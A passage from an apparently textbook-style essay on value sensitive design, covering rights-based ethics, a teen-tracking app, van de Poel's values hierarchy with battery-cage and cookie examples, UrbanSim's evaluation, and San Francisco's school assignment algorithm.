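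Aizenberg and van den Hoven put dignity first, and use the philosopher Moshe Halbertal's account of three ways to violate it. A person can suffer humiliation, for instance by losing control over how others represent her. Others can treat her as an exchangeable means to an end. They can also reject what she has to offer, as when an employer treats a whole community of workers as superfluous. Aizenberg and van den Hoven think large-scale data collection for online advertising treats people as means to profit. Their argument seems even stronger for pharmacies that would use people's illnesses to choose which advertisements to show them.

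Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat the Charter's rights as moral and social values and set aside how courts interpret them, so designers can go further than the law requires. A team that follows the law as judges apply it has a clear authority behind it, but the law may be outdated or unjust, or may not cover the case. Following the moral values behind the law, as they propose, lets the team correct those faults, but no court has endorsed its interpretation, so it again needs an ethical argument. Aizenberg and van den Hoven also acknowledge that human rights are controversial and that people in other cultures and political systems may well choose differently.

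A rights charter is still a better starting point than no list of values at all. Its text is public, representatives of many countries negotiated it, and a patient with no influence over the hospital can quote it. Courts have also developed ways to handle conflicts between rights. European judges typically ask whether a restriction on a right serves a legitimate aim, whether it would achieve that aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the right. Designers can ask the same questions long before a case reaches court.

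Law is the only one of the five grounds that can directly compel a sponsor. European data protection rules give health data special protection, and the pharmacies would normally need each patient's explicit consent to use it for advertising. Neither the hospital nor the pharmacies can overrule legislators, regulators or judges. But regulators tend to act after the harm, and a fine can't undo the disclosure once an employer has read a patient's data.

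### A phone app for tracking teenagers

All five grounds count against the pharmacies' original offer. A phone app that lets parents track their teenage children is a harder case, because parents and teenagers can both appeal to moral values. Parents want their children to be safe, and teenagers want privacy and a chance to grow up. The company also wants to sell the app, and parents usually pay for it.

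In *Parenting from the Pocket* (2010), the study that included the story of Paul and Ben, Czeskis and colleagues asked what such technology should do and whether anyone should build it. They interviewed nine teenagers and their parents, 18 people in total. Participants' views depended on what information the phone would share (they distinguished a teenager's mood from facts about the surroundings, such as location), whether there was an emergency, and whether the teenager received a notification. Nine families are too few to show how common any opinion is, but a team that asked only whether parents should be able to "monitor" their children would have missed all three distinctions.

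Routine secret tracking can be condemned on almost every ground. It is deceptive, and a parent who reads a son's messages may also learn his friend's secrets, as Paul did. A team that uses principlism would object that it ignores the teenager's autonomy, and one that uses virtue ethics might add that it teaches parents to spy and children to hide things. A teenager can't agree to something she doesn't know about, and it is hard to imagine teenagers accepting it in a fair discussion. It would probably also damage the relationship it is supposed to protect. The Nuffield Foundation's *The Monitored Generation* quotes a young person who said that if parents are spying, "you're not gonna want to talk to them about anything serious."

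Law is a partial exception. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from arbitrary interference with their privacy, and requires governments to respect parents' guidance in line with the child's growing capacities. Under the EU Charter, children may express their views freely, and adults should take those views into account according to the child's age and maturity. Read as moral values, these provisions count strongly against routine secret tracking. In many countries, though, the law leaves parents wide discretion over a child's phone, so a company could legally sell a secret tracking mode. If the company relied on legality alone, it might well decide on the basis of sales.

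The grounds also agree in a real emergency, where they all support disclosure. If a girl is lying unconscious after a car crash, nearly any moral theory would support telling her parents where she is, and she would almost certainly have agreed beforehand. Czeskis and colleagues identified the technical challenge of protecting a teenager's information strongly in ordinary situations while revealing it immediately in an emergency. The agreement depends on defining "emergency" narrowly. If parents can declare one whenever their daughter is twenty minutes late, the app in effect allows constant tracking.

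Different justifications give different answers about constant tracking that the teenager knows about. Safety and privacy both have moral standing, so moral standing alone can't settle the question. A utilitarian's answer depends heavily on evidence. In a policy paper for the British Academy, Hertog and colleagues find limited evidence that digital monitoring technologies work, and pronounced risks to family trust and to children's developing self-regulation. On that evidence, a utilitarian would probably oppose constant tracking as a normal practice, but would have to reconsider if a good trial showed that it saved lives. Someone who starts from autonomy would give such a trial less weight, at least for a seventeen-year-old, and would want the parents' access to shrink as the child grew up.

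Considered agreement would let each family decide. One sixteen-year-old may like her mother to know that she is walking home, while another, also quoted in the Nuffield Foundation's report, may feel that "my online world is my own business". But a teenager whose parents pay for her phone may agree only because they would otherwise take it away. A company could ask her in private, but it could not easily check what happened at home. The app may also reveal the movements of her friends, who usually have not agreed to it.

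A public procedure could produce a common rule, such as an age above which the app must ask the teenager's permission. Different countries might reasonably choose different ages. Most teenagers can't vote, so the organisers would have to include them deliberately. Otherwise, the only participants would be people who track teenagers and people who sell the tracking apps.

Changing who does the watching might reduce the conflict. *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025) describes a study in which researchers asked parents and teenagers about bringing other relatives into an app for joint oversight. Both groups saw value in it. A grandmother might judge a late return more calmly than an anxious father would, and a girl might tell her things she wouldn't tell him. But the change also gives more people access to the girl's information,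 so both groups' approval doesn't settle whether it is fair to her.

Parents, the company and the makers of phone operating systems hold most of the power in this case. A parent decides whether to install the app, the company chooses the app's settings, and the maker of the operating system can stop any app from secretly reading a phone's location. Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, examine how the distribution of power among such parties affects value sensitive design. A well-meaning app team may be unable to keep a promise of privacy because another company controls the data. A platform's rules may also protect teenagers better than a careless team would have done.

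The company can adopt a value with some confidence when all the grounds support it, even if its staff never settle which theory is true. They all support being honest with teenagers and getting help to them in a real emergency, so the company should commit to both. The grounds conflict on constant tracking, so the company has to say which one it relies on and accept that ground's weaknesses. It also has a practical reason to leave tracking off at first, since a family can turn it on later, but turning it off doesn't erase what a parent has already learned about a daughter's movements.

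## How values become requirements and features

Before the tracking company can keep its promise to be honest with teenagers, somebody has to decide what honesty requires, for instance that a girl should know whenever a parent looks up her location. Somebody then has to turn this requirement into a feature a programmer can build, such as a notice on her screen within ten seconds. Van de Poel (2013), in *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, observed that writers on value sensitive design had paid relatively little attention to these steps, and proposed that designers set them out in a chart called a values hierarchy.

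### Going down the chart and going up

The chart has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm prescribes or restricts action. In design, the important norms usually specify an end that the product should achieve. The end may be open, as in "maximise safety", a definite target or a minimum condition. In the tracking app, honesty is the value, "a teenager should know when a parent looks up her location" is a norm, and the ten-second notice is a requirement.

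Designers move down the chart by specification, which means adding detail about what has to happen, when, to whom and how. They cannot deduce this detail from the layer above. Honesty does not imply ten seconds rather than a minute, and some families might think a weekly summary is honest enough. A good reason for the value is therefore not automatically a good reason for the requirement.

Each item is there "for the sake of" the one above it. The notice exists for the sake of the teenager's knowledge, and her knowledge matters for the sake of honesty. The relation runs only one way, since it would be absurd to value honesty for the sake of sending notices. A requirement may be a means to the item above it, a part of that item, or only a way to remove an obstacle to it. For example, translating the notice would remove an obstacle for a girl who reads Turkish better than English.

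Van de Poel expects most teams to work in both directions. Working up from a feature to its purpose is especially useful when the team has inherited the feature. If the hospital's old registration form has a question about every patient's religion, the engineers can ask why it is there. If the chaplain needs the information, an optional question would do. If nobody can give a reason, the engineers can delete the question.

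### Space for a hen

Van de Poel's main example is the battery cage for laying hens. Its designers wanted efficiency, which they could easily specify in terms of eggs per hen, egg weight, feed used per kilogram of eggs, and the number of birds that died. By the 1960s critics complained that the cages reduced chickens to production machines, but the engineers did not know what a cage had to provide for the hens' welfare.

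The answer came mostly from ethologists, the biologists who study how animals behave in natural surroundings. They reasoned that a hen has certain needs and behaves abnormally when she cannot meet them. Over the years this work produced four norms: hens should have adequate living space, nests to lay in, litter for scratching and dust bathing, and perches to rest on. A British government committee in the 1960s held that an animal should at least have room to get up, lie down, turn round, groom itself and stretch its limbs without difficulty.

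European legislators twice translated these norms into numerical requirements. The 1980s rules applied to battery cages that came into use from 1988. A 1999 directive banned new traditional cages from 2003 and in effect phased out the rest by 2012. It also set requirements for enriched cages, which have areas for nests, litter and perches, and for alternatives such as aviaries, where hens live on several levels.

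| Minimum | Traditional cage, 1980s rules | Enriched cage, 1999 rules | Aviary, 1999 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space per hen | 450 cm² | 750 cm², of which 600 cm² usable | About 1,100 cm² usable (nine hens per square metre) |
| Nests | No requirement | A nest | One for every seven hens, or 1 m² of group nest for up to 120 |
| Litter | No requirement | Enough for pecking and scratching | 250 cm² per hen, over at least a third of the ground |
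| Perches | No requirement | 15 cm per hen | 15 cm per hen, without sharp edges |

The 1980s rules also required 10 cm of feeding trough per hen, a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the cage, and a floor slope of no more than 14%. These numbers all concern the first norm, living space, and the space they guaranteed was less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. Traditional cages had no room for nests, litter or perches, so requiring them would have banned the equipment most egg farmers used, which legislators thought economically undesirable. The cost of eggs thus influenced what the law treated as welfare, though this might not be apparent from the measurements alone.

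A values hierarchy makes the omission obvious, because three of the four norms have no design requirements under them. Designers have to make value judgements whenever they specify anything, and van de Poel thinks the hierarchy is useful largely because it lets outsiders see which ones they made.

### When a specification is good enough

Van de Poel gives two conditions for the step from a value to norms, and one for the step from a norm to requirements:

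1. Each norm should be an appropriate response to the value.
2. The norms together should be a sufficient response to it.
3. Any design that meets the requirements should also satisfy the norm.

The appropriate response to a value depends on the situation. Someone looking at a sunset responds properly to its beauty by enjoying it rather than asking how to improve it. An architect who cares about beauty has to put it into the building, since there is nothing to admire yet. Under the second condition, designers cannot choose one convenient response and ignore the rest. Van de Poel finds the 1980s rules inadequate by this condition because a cage could meet every requirement and still give a hen nowhere to nest, scratch or perch.

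To illustrate the third condition, he takes the norm "maximise the operational safety of a chemical plant". Engineers might specify this as minimising the probability of fatal accidents during proper operation by adding redundant safety valves. But safety also includes not injuring people. If statistics show that deaths and injuries rise and fall together in this kind of plant, the requirement is adequate as it stands; otherwise, the engineers need a further requirement about injuries. So whether a specification is adequate can depend on empirical facts. Whether 450 cm² is adequate also depends on something engineers can measure. If a hen cannot stretch her wings in that space, the figure fails even the one norm it was meant to satisfy.

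Several specifications may pass all three tests. The textbook chapter *Designing for Values* gives the example of a bridge that must hold five times its expected load, which engineers can achieve with many different structures. That freedom is harmless because every structure must meet the same margin of safety. It is more of a problem when the law sets two different standards. Under the 1999 directive, a hen in an enriched cage gets 600 cm² of usable space, while one in an aviary gets nearly twice as much. The different layouts may justify different figures, or the lower one may have been a concession to farmers who wanted to keep cages. Van de Poel concedes that his conditions do not settle such choices. Under those conditions, though, anyone defending the lower figure still has to explain why a hen needs less room in a cage.

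### Rival meanings of one value

People can also disagree about what a value means before they reach the norms. Van de Poel calls clarifying a value "conceptualisation", and he separates it from specification because it adds no new content. The ethologists conceptualised animal welfare as the satisfaction of natural needs. A critic could reply that what is natural is not always good, and define welfare by how animals feel, perhaps using measurements of stress. A farmer might then have to prove that his hens were calm, whether or not they had dust baths.

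*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's report of a lecture by van de Poel, objects that his chart has no layer for this step. It proposes a fourth layer, between values and norms, and supports the proposal with an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum that fits the imaginary hospital. Designers who have to protect privacy in a patient records system may let only authorised staff open each field of a record. A critic who thinks privacy means control over information about oneself might want only the patient to have access by default.

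The extra layer seems worth having. Without it, the hospital's engineers could spend months refining the list of who may open which field, and assume that patients kept complaining because the list was still too long. The patients might instead be objecting to the hospital writing the list at all.

Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, applies three conceptions of privacy to a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible, store it anonymously where it can and delete it after a time. If privacy is control, the app needs a screen where users decide who sees what, and a database that records their choices and lets them change them. If privacy is what Nissenbaum calls "contextual integrity", information should move only in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. Most people think it appropriate for their doctor, but not their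 employer, to have their medical data, so the designers would have to establish such rules beforehand and build them into the app.

These designs overlap, and an app that collects little data will usually satisfy everyone. They call for different behavior when a user wants to do something unusual, such as send his psychiatric history to his employer to explain a long absence. An app built for user control should let him, while one built for contextual integrity might refuse, or at least ask whether the employer had pressured him. A team that promises "privacy" without saying which kind has not yet decided how its app should handle this request.

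### Informed consent in a web browser

The browser project of the late 1990s followed one project value from a definition to working software. Its five criteria for informed consent, which Friedman, Felten and their colleagues based partly on the Belmont Report, a set of American guidelines for protecting people who take part in research, do roughly the work of norms on van de Poel's chart:

- **Disclosure**: the person receives accurate information about the benefits and harms she might reasonably expect.
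- **Comprehension**: she interprets that information accurately.
- **Voluntariness**: nobody controls or coerces her decision.
- **Competence**: she has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities that consent requires.
- **Agreement**: she has a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw at any time.

Millett, Friedman and Felten used these criteria in *Cookies and web browser design* to identify six remaining problems in Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, and proposed a remedy for each. Friedman and colleagues report that the browsers failed on disclosure because they gave users some information about cookies, but not the potential harms and benefits of accepting a particular one. The browsers could warn users that a site was trying to store a cookie, but not that it was trying to use one, or why.

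The other two faults concern agreement. Internet Explorer users who wanted no third-party cookies (those from a company other than the site they were visiting) had to decline them one at a time, which few people would have had the patience to do. The default setting was worse because it accepted every cookie, even though a novice who never opened the settings had not agreed to anything.

The sidebar that the team added to Mozilla showed third-party cookies in red and the rest in green, where users could notice them without giving them full attention. Clicking an entry opened a tool for managing that cookie, with information about it and about cookies in general, so the information came when the user had a reason to care. The red entries serve disclosure, which in turn serves consent.

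The design meets Van de Poel's second condition better for some requirements than for others. It has features that support disclosure, comprehension and agreement, although a user who cannot tell red from green would miss some of the disclosed information. No feature supports competence, because the sidebar looks the same to an adult and an eight-year-old, and a browser has no good way to tell which of them is using it.

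After testing early versions, the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, which limited how designers could pursue the other five. The team saw that users might answer requests by rote, and that a stream of requests about trivial cookies might make them stop paying attention before an important one arrived. On van de Poel's chart, where norms sit above requirements, a discovery about the requirements had led to a new norm.

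Later research complicates the sixth criterion. In *Okay, whatever* (Habib, Li and colleagues, 2022), 1,109 people did a shopping task on a prototype website, each with one of twelve versions of a cookie notice. The version that best met several design objectives at once completely blocked the page until the shopper chose among the cookie options, and kept a button on the screen for changing the choice later. The button supports the idea that agreement should be ongoing, but blocking the page is nearly the opposite of using a quiet sidebar. The experiment does not show that minimal distraction was a mistake, because each shopper saw one notice on one site, whereas the Mozilla team was worried about the effect on people's attention of seeing hundreds.

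Websites show how easily a requirement can replace the norm it was supposed to serve. Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) observe that most sites treat one click at the end of a long, opaque privacy policy as agreement. Such a site can meet the requirement "obtain a click" even if no user understands the policy, so it fails van de Poel's third condition. Some legal scholars now want companies to produce reliable evidence that people understood the important terms. Ma and colleagues study how to provide this evidence by adding small learning steps to the process, which they call "pedagogical friction". Adding more friction distracts users more, so designers who adopt the idea will have to save it for the most important terms.

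### How each source of value enters a design

The browser team could let a single value shape the whole design. UrbanSim's designers had to deal with project, stakeholder and designer values at once, and they treated them differently.

Project values apply to every design choice, including those about parts of the system that users never see. Partly for credibility, the UrbanSim team chose not to forecast growth with an abstract mathematical technique and instead simulated households, businesses and property developers, whose behaviour a sceptic can follow and dispute. Because accountability was one of its three commitments, the team also wrote its code as clearly as it could and released it under the GNU Public License, which lets other people use and alter it. Borning and colleagues reported that, as a result, groups were applying the system to Paris and Taipei.

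The team also made its working methods public, posting its plans, bug reports and feature requests on the project's website. A real traffic light in the laboratory turned yellow while the software's automatic tests were running, green if they all passed and red if any failed, and a copy of the light appeared online. These tests checked only whether the code did what the programmers expected, and checking whether the forecasts were fair needs a different kind of test.

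Stakeholder values usually become options that users can select or ignore. Walkable neighbourhoods, for example, matter a great deal to some residents and very little to others. UrbanSim's team had promised not to favour any such value, so it could not score walkable plans higher. But the team was also committed to democracy and to fairness between modes of transport, and both commitments were reasons to make walking visible, so it gave work on walkability a higher priority.

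The consequences extended to the software's underlying design, because simulating walking required a finer map. In the team's simulation of Eugene and Springfield, each cell of the map was 150 metres square, so a zone one kilometre square would contain about 44 cells. Somebody has to find data for all of them, and that work falls on every user, including those who never look at a figure about pedestrians. Only viewing the results is optional. One resident can look at the shares of trips that people make by car, public transport, bicycle and foot, while another looks at house prices.

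The team also knew that people would raise concerns it had not foreseen, and three technical decisions made these easier to accommodate. It kept the component models as separate as possible, so that programmers could improve or add one without rewriting the others. It used agile development, which let it change the software quickly as new concerns emerged. And it had the simulation write its results to an SQL database, which people can search with a standard language, instead of calculating each indicator inside the models. If a tenants' group asked how many poor households would live near a bus route, and the database already held incomes and routes, a programmer could write a query in an afternoon. Residents were unlikely to ask for a results database, but without one the team would have had to tell many of them that their question would take too much work to answer.

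Designer values become requirements only if project values support them. Suppose an UrbanSim programmer cycles to work and wants the simulation to include bicycles. Her enthusiasm may help her notice that the software omits them, but it is not a reason to add them. She can raise the omission at a design review, where her colleagues should ask whether any project value supports the change. Fairness does, for the same reason it supported walking. If she also wanted the map to open on the cycling figures, she would have to persuade her colleagues to adopt cycling as a project value, and UrbanSim's commitment to fairness would rule that out.

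In the hospital, accountability would likewise apply everywhere, so the chief surgeon should not be able to turn off the access log. Patients could choose in their settings to get a message whenever somebody opens their record. The engineers' wish for open data would stay out of the design unless the hospital adopted it.

Giving users a setting sometimes doesn't meet stakeholders' needs. The default applies to everyone who never changes it, as happened with cookies. One person's settings also can't prevent some harms. For example, a patient who has set everything to "private" can still appear in the results of an open query about her village. If only a system-wide rule can protect a value, leaving it to individual choice in practice means rejecting it. The hospital should then decide openly whether to make privacy a project value.

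### Requirements that conflict

When a team designs for several values, some of the requirements will conflict. Van de Poel's chart for aviaries lists litter on at least a third of the ground for the hens' welfare, but it also lists reducing litter under environmental sustainability, to limit the ammonia that hen houses give off.

In 2024 van de Poel grouped the ways of handling such conflicts into four. Designers can **optimise**, by putting both values on one scale and looking for the best total. Here they would have to decide how much ammonia to accept in exchange for a dust bath, and whoever decides that largely determines the result. They can **satisfice**, by setting a minimum for litter and a maximum for emissions and accepting any aviary that meets both, which works only if such an aviary exists. They can **respecify** one of the values. Using less litter is only one way to reduce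 ammonia, and the chart also lists automatic manure drying, so if drying reduces emissions enough, the hens can keep their litter. Or they can **innovate**, perhaps by finding a litter that gives off less ammonia.

It makes sense to try respecification and innovation first, since they may not require anyone to give something up. Friedman and colleagues made a related point in 2006, advising designers to treat most value conflicts as constraints on the range of possible designs instead of as choices between two sides. In one of their examples, an older person is considering a video system that would let relatives check on her. She does not mind her family knowing that she has company, but she does not want them to know who it is, because she might have a new friend and "it's not their business". A designer who knew only that she disliked the system might look for a compromise between her privacy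 and her family's peace of mind. A designer who knew her reason could propose a sensor that reports a visitor without showing a face, which might satisfy both.

Better design cannot resolve every conflict between values. Van de Poel's example is a car that should be both safe and sustainable. A lighter car uses less energy, but airbags and anti-lock brakes add weight. Better materials may help for a while, but at some point the designers have to decide how much extra fuel use to accept for a safety feature. They should record this trade-off so that nobody later mistakes the result for a technical necessity.

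When the conflict is between people, a team can use the hierarchy to locate the disagreement. Verma and colleagues found with fusion plants that opponents may share a value and differ only about a norm. Van de Poel adds that they may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, or what it means. They can sometimes agree on the same requirements for different reasons, which he compares with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus". For example, the health authority wants the hospital's access log for accountability, while patients may want it to deter prying clerks.

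Agreement of this sort is useful but can be fragile. If the hospital proposed to keep the log for thirty years, the authority might welcome the change, but patients might object because the log also shows which clinics they attended. The team could foresee this dispute because it had recorded why each side wanted the log. Van de Poel also warns that a negotiated compromise may mostly reflect the wishes of powerful stakeholders. Even a design that all the participants accept can still be unfair to people who were left out of the negotiation.

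### Where policy has to do the work

An access log helps against a prying clerk only if somebody reads it and a manager is willing to act. So the hospital needs rules for who checks the log, how often, and what happens to staff who abuse their access. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues advise teams to design technology and "social structure" together, because the two may solve a problem that neither could solve alone. The software company with the groupware did this when it considered anonymous posts alongside its rules for performance reviews.

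The browser project ran into the same limit. *Some Conclusions from Our Work*, a University of Washington lecture slide from the project, says that some remedies were difficult or no longer possible because they required changes outside the browser. A browser can show a user why a site wants a cookie only if the site gives a reason, and it cannot check whether that reason is true. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of websites that collected identifying information neither told users nor asked for their consent. In a poll that year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask. A browser sidebar could not have closed that gap because the sites themselves had to change, and many would have done so only if a law required it.

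Laws can also help designers who want to do better. Market demand for alternatives to the battery cage was low, so a manufacturer who added nests and perches out of conscience would probably have lost sales to cheaper rivals. Once the 1999 directive applied to everyone, no manufacturer had to bear that disadvantage alone. The directive could require enriched cages and aviaries only because designers had developed them.

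After van de Poel's 2018 lecture, an audience member asked whether a person who cares about animal welfare should refuse to design a battery cage. He agreed that this was an important moral question and said that his approach did not cover it. A team can complete a values hierarchy for a cage, with a norm under every value and a measurement under every norm, without considering whether hens should live in cages. The team has to raise that question separately, preferably before anyone starts measuring.

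Manufacturers made light bulbs more efficient, and people responded by using more lamps in more places, which cancelled some of the expected saving. Each bulb still used less electricity, as its requirements specified. A company committed to sustainability, and not only to efficiency, would also have to consider how many lamps people install. It could add timers or sensors that switch off the lights in an empty room. But if people buy more lamps because lighting is cheap, a tax on electricity may be more effective, and only a government can impose one.

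## How to test whether a system supports its values

Anyone testing whether a system supports a value first has to decide whether to examine the designers' plans, the product or what happens when people use it. For example, a laboratory test of the efficient light bulbs would not have revealed the extra lamps that people installed, and a household's electricity bill would not have shown that each bulb worked.

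### Intended, embodied and realised values

Kroes and van de Poel's account in *Can technology embody values?* (2014) helps distinguish three kinds of value. **Intended values** are the ones designers aim to support. A technology has an **embodied value** if people designed it for that value and, when used properly, it promotes the value because of that design. **Realised values** are the ones people actually get from using it.

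Suppose the engineers at the imaginary hospital want to protect privacy, so they give each nurse her own password, which opens only certain records. If this keeps out everyone who has no legitimate reason to read a record, the system embodies privacy. But nurses on a busy ward may stay logged in all day under one name, and then patients do not get that privacy in practice. If a programming error lets every password open every record, the system does not embody privacy, even though the engineers intended it to.

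Each kind of value needs different evidence. A tester can learn about intended values from the project's documents and designers, and about embodied values from a trial in which people follow the system's instructions. Realised values require observation after release. Outcomes alone can mislead. For example, if a burglar steals one patient's file, the theft does not show that the software protects privacy poorly.

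Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that defining a technology's values partly by its designers' intentions makes those values hard to know and unable to change. He prefers to ask which actions the technology makes more likely in given circumstances. This is more practical for a hospital with an old system, which can't ask the retired engineers what they intended but can see that the search page makes it easy for staff to look up a neighbour's records.

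The definition also implies, awkwardly, that a records system that regularly spread gossip would not embody a disregard for privacy, because nobody designed it to spread gossip. Testers do not have to settle this dispute, because they should look for harmful effects whether or not anyone intended them. Once designers know that a harm recurs, they can no longer excuse it by saying they did not intend it.

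### A different test for each source

Project values are commitments, and staff liking a system doesn't make up for failing to meet one. These values therefore work best as pass or fail criteria, which the team should write down before it sees any results. For accountability, the hospital's auditors could randomly pick 200 occasions when someone opened a record, and pass the system only if the log names the right person every time. Six months after launch, they could repeat the test and also check whether anyone had acted on the suspicious entries.

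The project has not promised to fulfil every stakeholder value, so a fair test checks whether each group can pursue or defend what it cares about. UrbanSim's testers could ask an environmentalist and a farmer to find the figures most relevant to their concerns. If the environmentalist needed five minutes and the farmer forty, the software would be supporting them unequally even though both succeeded, and an average of about 22 minutes would hide the difference.

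People often need to defend a value against someone else, so a test may need an opponent. The hospital could ask volunteers to use the privacy settings to hide an invented psychiatric appointment, then ask a clerk to try to find it.

Testers check whether the designers' own values have influenced the system without being declared. They could ask someone with different sympathies to arrange the first screen using the same simulation results. The original designers would then have to justify their choices with a project value wherever the two versions differed. Testers can also read the record of corrections. If programmers took up to a week to fix errors that understated pollution but three months to fix those that overstated it, they may have been favouring one side without realising it.

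A system needs to be tested more than once. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues point out in *Value Change and Technological Design* that existing approaches tend to establish the relevant values at one point in the design process, although values change. Sustainability, for example, was not always a relevant value in the design of energy technologies. A power station that met all its builders' criteria could therefore fail the criteria its neighbours would choose now.

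### Twenty residents judge UrbanSim

UrbanSim's team let three organisations argue for their views inside software that was supposed to be fair. Friedman and colleagues wanted to know whether this would damage the software's potential for legitimation, the process by which affected people come to accept a system's use in a decision as rightful. They predicted it would not, as long as the advocacy was clearly separate from the technical documentation.

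For a study published in 2008, the researchers recruited ten women and ten men from four Seattle neighbourhoods, using flyers and local email lists. The participants were 19 to 63 years old, with an average age of 42. Each gave a 90-minute interview, which began with small tasks, such as identifying a main point of an organisation's pages. The researchers varied whether participants saw those pages or the documentation first, so that the order would not favour either.

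Participants then answered seven questions about each part of the system and about the whole. For the last two, they had to imagine that the part was the only information UrbanSim provided about its indicators.

| Judgement | Each organisation's pages | Framework for organisations' pages | Technical documentation | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned or coherent | 85–95% | 82% | 90% | 85% |
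| Informative | 80% | 89% | 89% | 100% |
| Useful for supporting diverse opinions | 37–68% | 83% | 85% | 100% |
| Useful for advocating certain views | 70–95% | 94% | 71% | 89% |
| Useful for the democratic process | 67–90% | 89% | 70% | 89% |
| All right on its own | 15–30% | 25% | 20% | 55% |
| Does not unfairly discriminate | 10–25% | 35% | 35% | 55% |

The whole system did very well on the first five questions and much less well on the last two. Part of the drop comes from how the researchers counted uncertainty. They left out people who answered "can't tell" to the first five questions, but on the last two they counted unsure answers against the system. So the other 45% included people who were unsure whether UrbanSim discriminated unfairly, as well as people who thought it did.

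To check whether a majority could be due to chance, Friedman and colleagues used a binomial test. This asks how often a result at least as far from half would occur if every participant had tossed a coin. For the 89% who thought the system useful for the democratic process, the answer is about once in a thousand. For the 55% on discrimination, or 11 people out of 20, it is about 82 times in a hundred, so the result is not significantly different from half. (The paper also marks a result of 56% on another question as significant, which cannot be right with so few people.)

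The study was too small to show whether UrbanSim passed or failed on perceived fairness. If the twenty participants had been a random sample, the true share of residents who would have cleared the system could plausibly have been anywhere from about a third to three quarters, so the result does not show that residents were evenly divided. A majority would have been statistically significant only if at least 15 of the twenty had cleared the system. Even if 70% of all residents would have cleared it, a sample of twenty would reach 15 only about two times in five.

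Comparing the parts with the whole is more informative. Friedman and colleagues defined three levels of completeness. Level 1 was the three organisations' individual pages. Level 2 was the technical documentation and the general framework for such pages, which could hold any number of organisations. Level 3 was the whole system. A participant counted as supporting a level only if she answered favourably about every part of it.

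The researchers used Cochran's Q, a test of whether the same people's yes or no answers differ across several conditions. They found differences between the levels on three questions: diverse opinions, whether the material was all right on its own, and unfair discrimination. They then compared the levels in pairs with McNemar's test, which is based only on the people whose answers changed between the two levels.

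| Favourable about every part of the level | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for supporting diverse opinions | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| All right on its own | 5% | 5% | 55% |
| Does not unfairly discriminate | 5% | not reported | 55% |

One participant judged all three organisations' pages free of discrimination, and eleven judged the whole system free of it. The reported p-value of 0.002 implies that ten people became more favourable and nobody became less so. The difference between Level 2 and Level 3 was significant on the other two questions but not on this one.

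The scoring rule exaggerates these contrasts. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would support Level 3 half the time but Level 1 only one time in eight, because Level 1 requires three favourable answers. The rule does not explain the whole trend, though. No single part scored above 35% on discrimination, or above 30% on being all right by itself. For these participants, putting advocacy next to documentation seems to have made the system more acceptable than either was alone, as the team had predicted.

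The team had expected people to see the technical documentation as separate from advocacy, but 71% thought it useful for advocating particular views. One participant explained that "you have to have facts to advocate for a viewpoint". Testers looking for designers' influence should therefore examine the technical documentation as carefully as the pages that openly advocate a view.

All participants had attended college, and half had a postgraduate degree. People who struggle with technical documents, or who expect official forecasts to ignore their neighbourhood, might have been more suspicious. Some participants did notice that less organised groups had no access of their own.

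The interviews also measured perceived bias, so a biased system with an attractive layout could score well. To look for actual bias, the team could have checked whether the errors in its test forecast for Eugene and Springfield were larger in poor districts than in rich ones.

The participants in the UrbanSim study faced no real consequences, such as losing a house to a freeway. Friedman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet evaluate UrbanSim in a major public decision, but testing early meant they could still change the design. They also conceded that thoughtful designers using traditional methods might sometimes have built much the same thing. The study compared UrbanSim only with its own parts, so it cannot show how much value sensitive design contributed.

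### School places in San Francisco

San Francisco's school district adopted a new school assignment system in 2011, hoping to reduce segregation, give children equitable access to opportunities and make the process transparent. In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) tested the system against these values.

Families rank as many of the city's public schools as they like, and the district assigns places using a version of an algorithm called top trading cycles. In each round, every child points to her favourite school that still has room, and every school points to the child with the highest priority there. Wherever the pointing forms a loop, the children in it get the places they want, and the rest go on to the next round. Elementary schools give priority to siblings of current pupils and then to children from the areas whose schools have the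 lowest test scores. In theory, no family can gain by lying about its preferences.

In December 2018 the city's Board of Education found that segregation had increased and voted to replace the system. The city was also changing, so the increase alone does not prove that the algorithm caused it. But many schools had become more segregated than their surrounding neighbourhoods, which is harder to explain by changes in where people lived.

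To find out what had gone wrong, Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 parents and analysed 128 posts by 83 people from 12 Reddit threads. They also studied the applications of 4,594 children who were due to start kindergarten in 2017. About 15% of them qualified for the priority for underserved areas.

| Kindergarten applicants, 2017 | With priority | Without priority |
|---|---|---|
| Received their first choice | 96% | 58% |
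| Schools ranked, on average | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Third graders meeting English standards at the school they joined | 45.0% | 57.2% |

Judged by first choices, the system gave underserved children a very large advantage, but they still joined schools with lower results than other children did. The priority did help. At the average school in their own neighbourhoods, only 31.6% of third graders met the standard, and the priority closed about half of the gap between those schools and the ones other children joined. Test scores are a crude measure of a school, as Robertson and colleagues acknowledge, but the 96% was hardly enough for a district that had promised equitable access.

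A family's first-choice school reflects what the family can manage as well as what it wants. One mother without a car said a suggested school was three blocks uphill, too far to take a kindergartner with special needs in the rain. An advisory council of African American parents had also raised concerns about racism in racially diverse classrooms. Robertson and colleagues could not say how much each reason mattered. But preferences differed by race and income, and an algorithm that efficiently satisfied those preferences would reproduce the differences in the classrooms.

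Transparency failed in another way. The procedure has exact rules, so the district could in principle explain any child's place. But none of the interviewed parents felt they clearly understood it, and one said it "could be bingo in the background for all I know". Many called it "the lottery", although chance only breaks ties. Some swapped tactics for beating it, which suggests they did not know or did not believe that honest rankings could not hurt them. Publishing the rules gave these parents little of what they wanted from transparency, such as a realistic idea of their chances.

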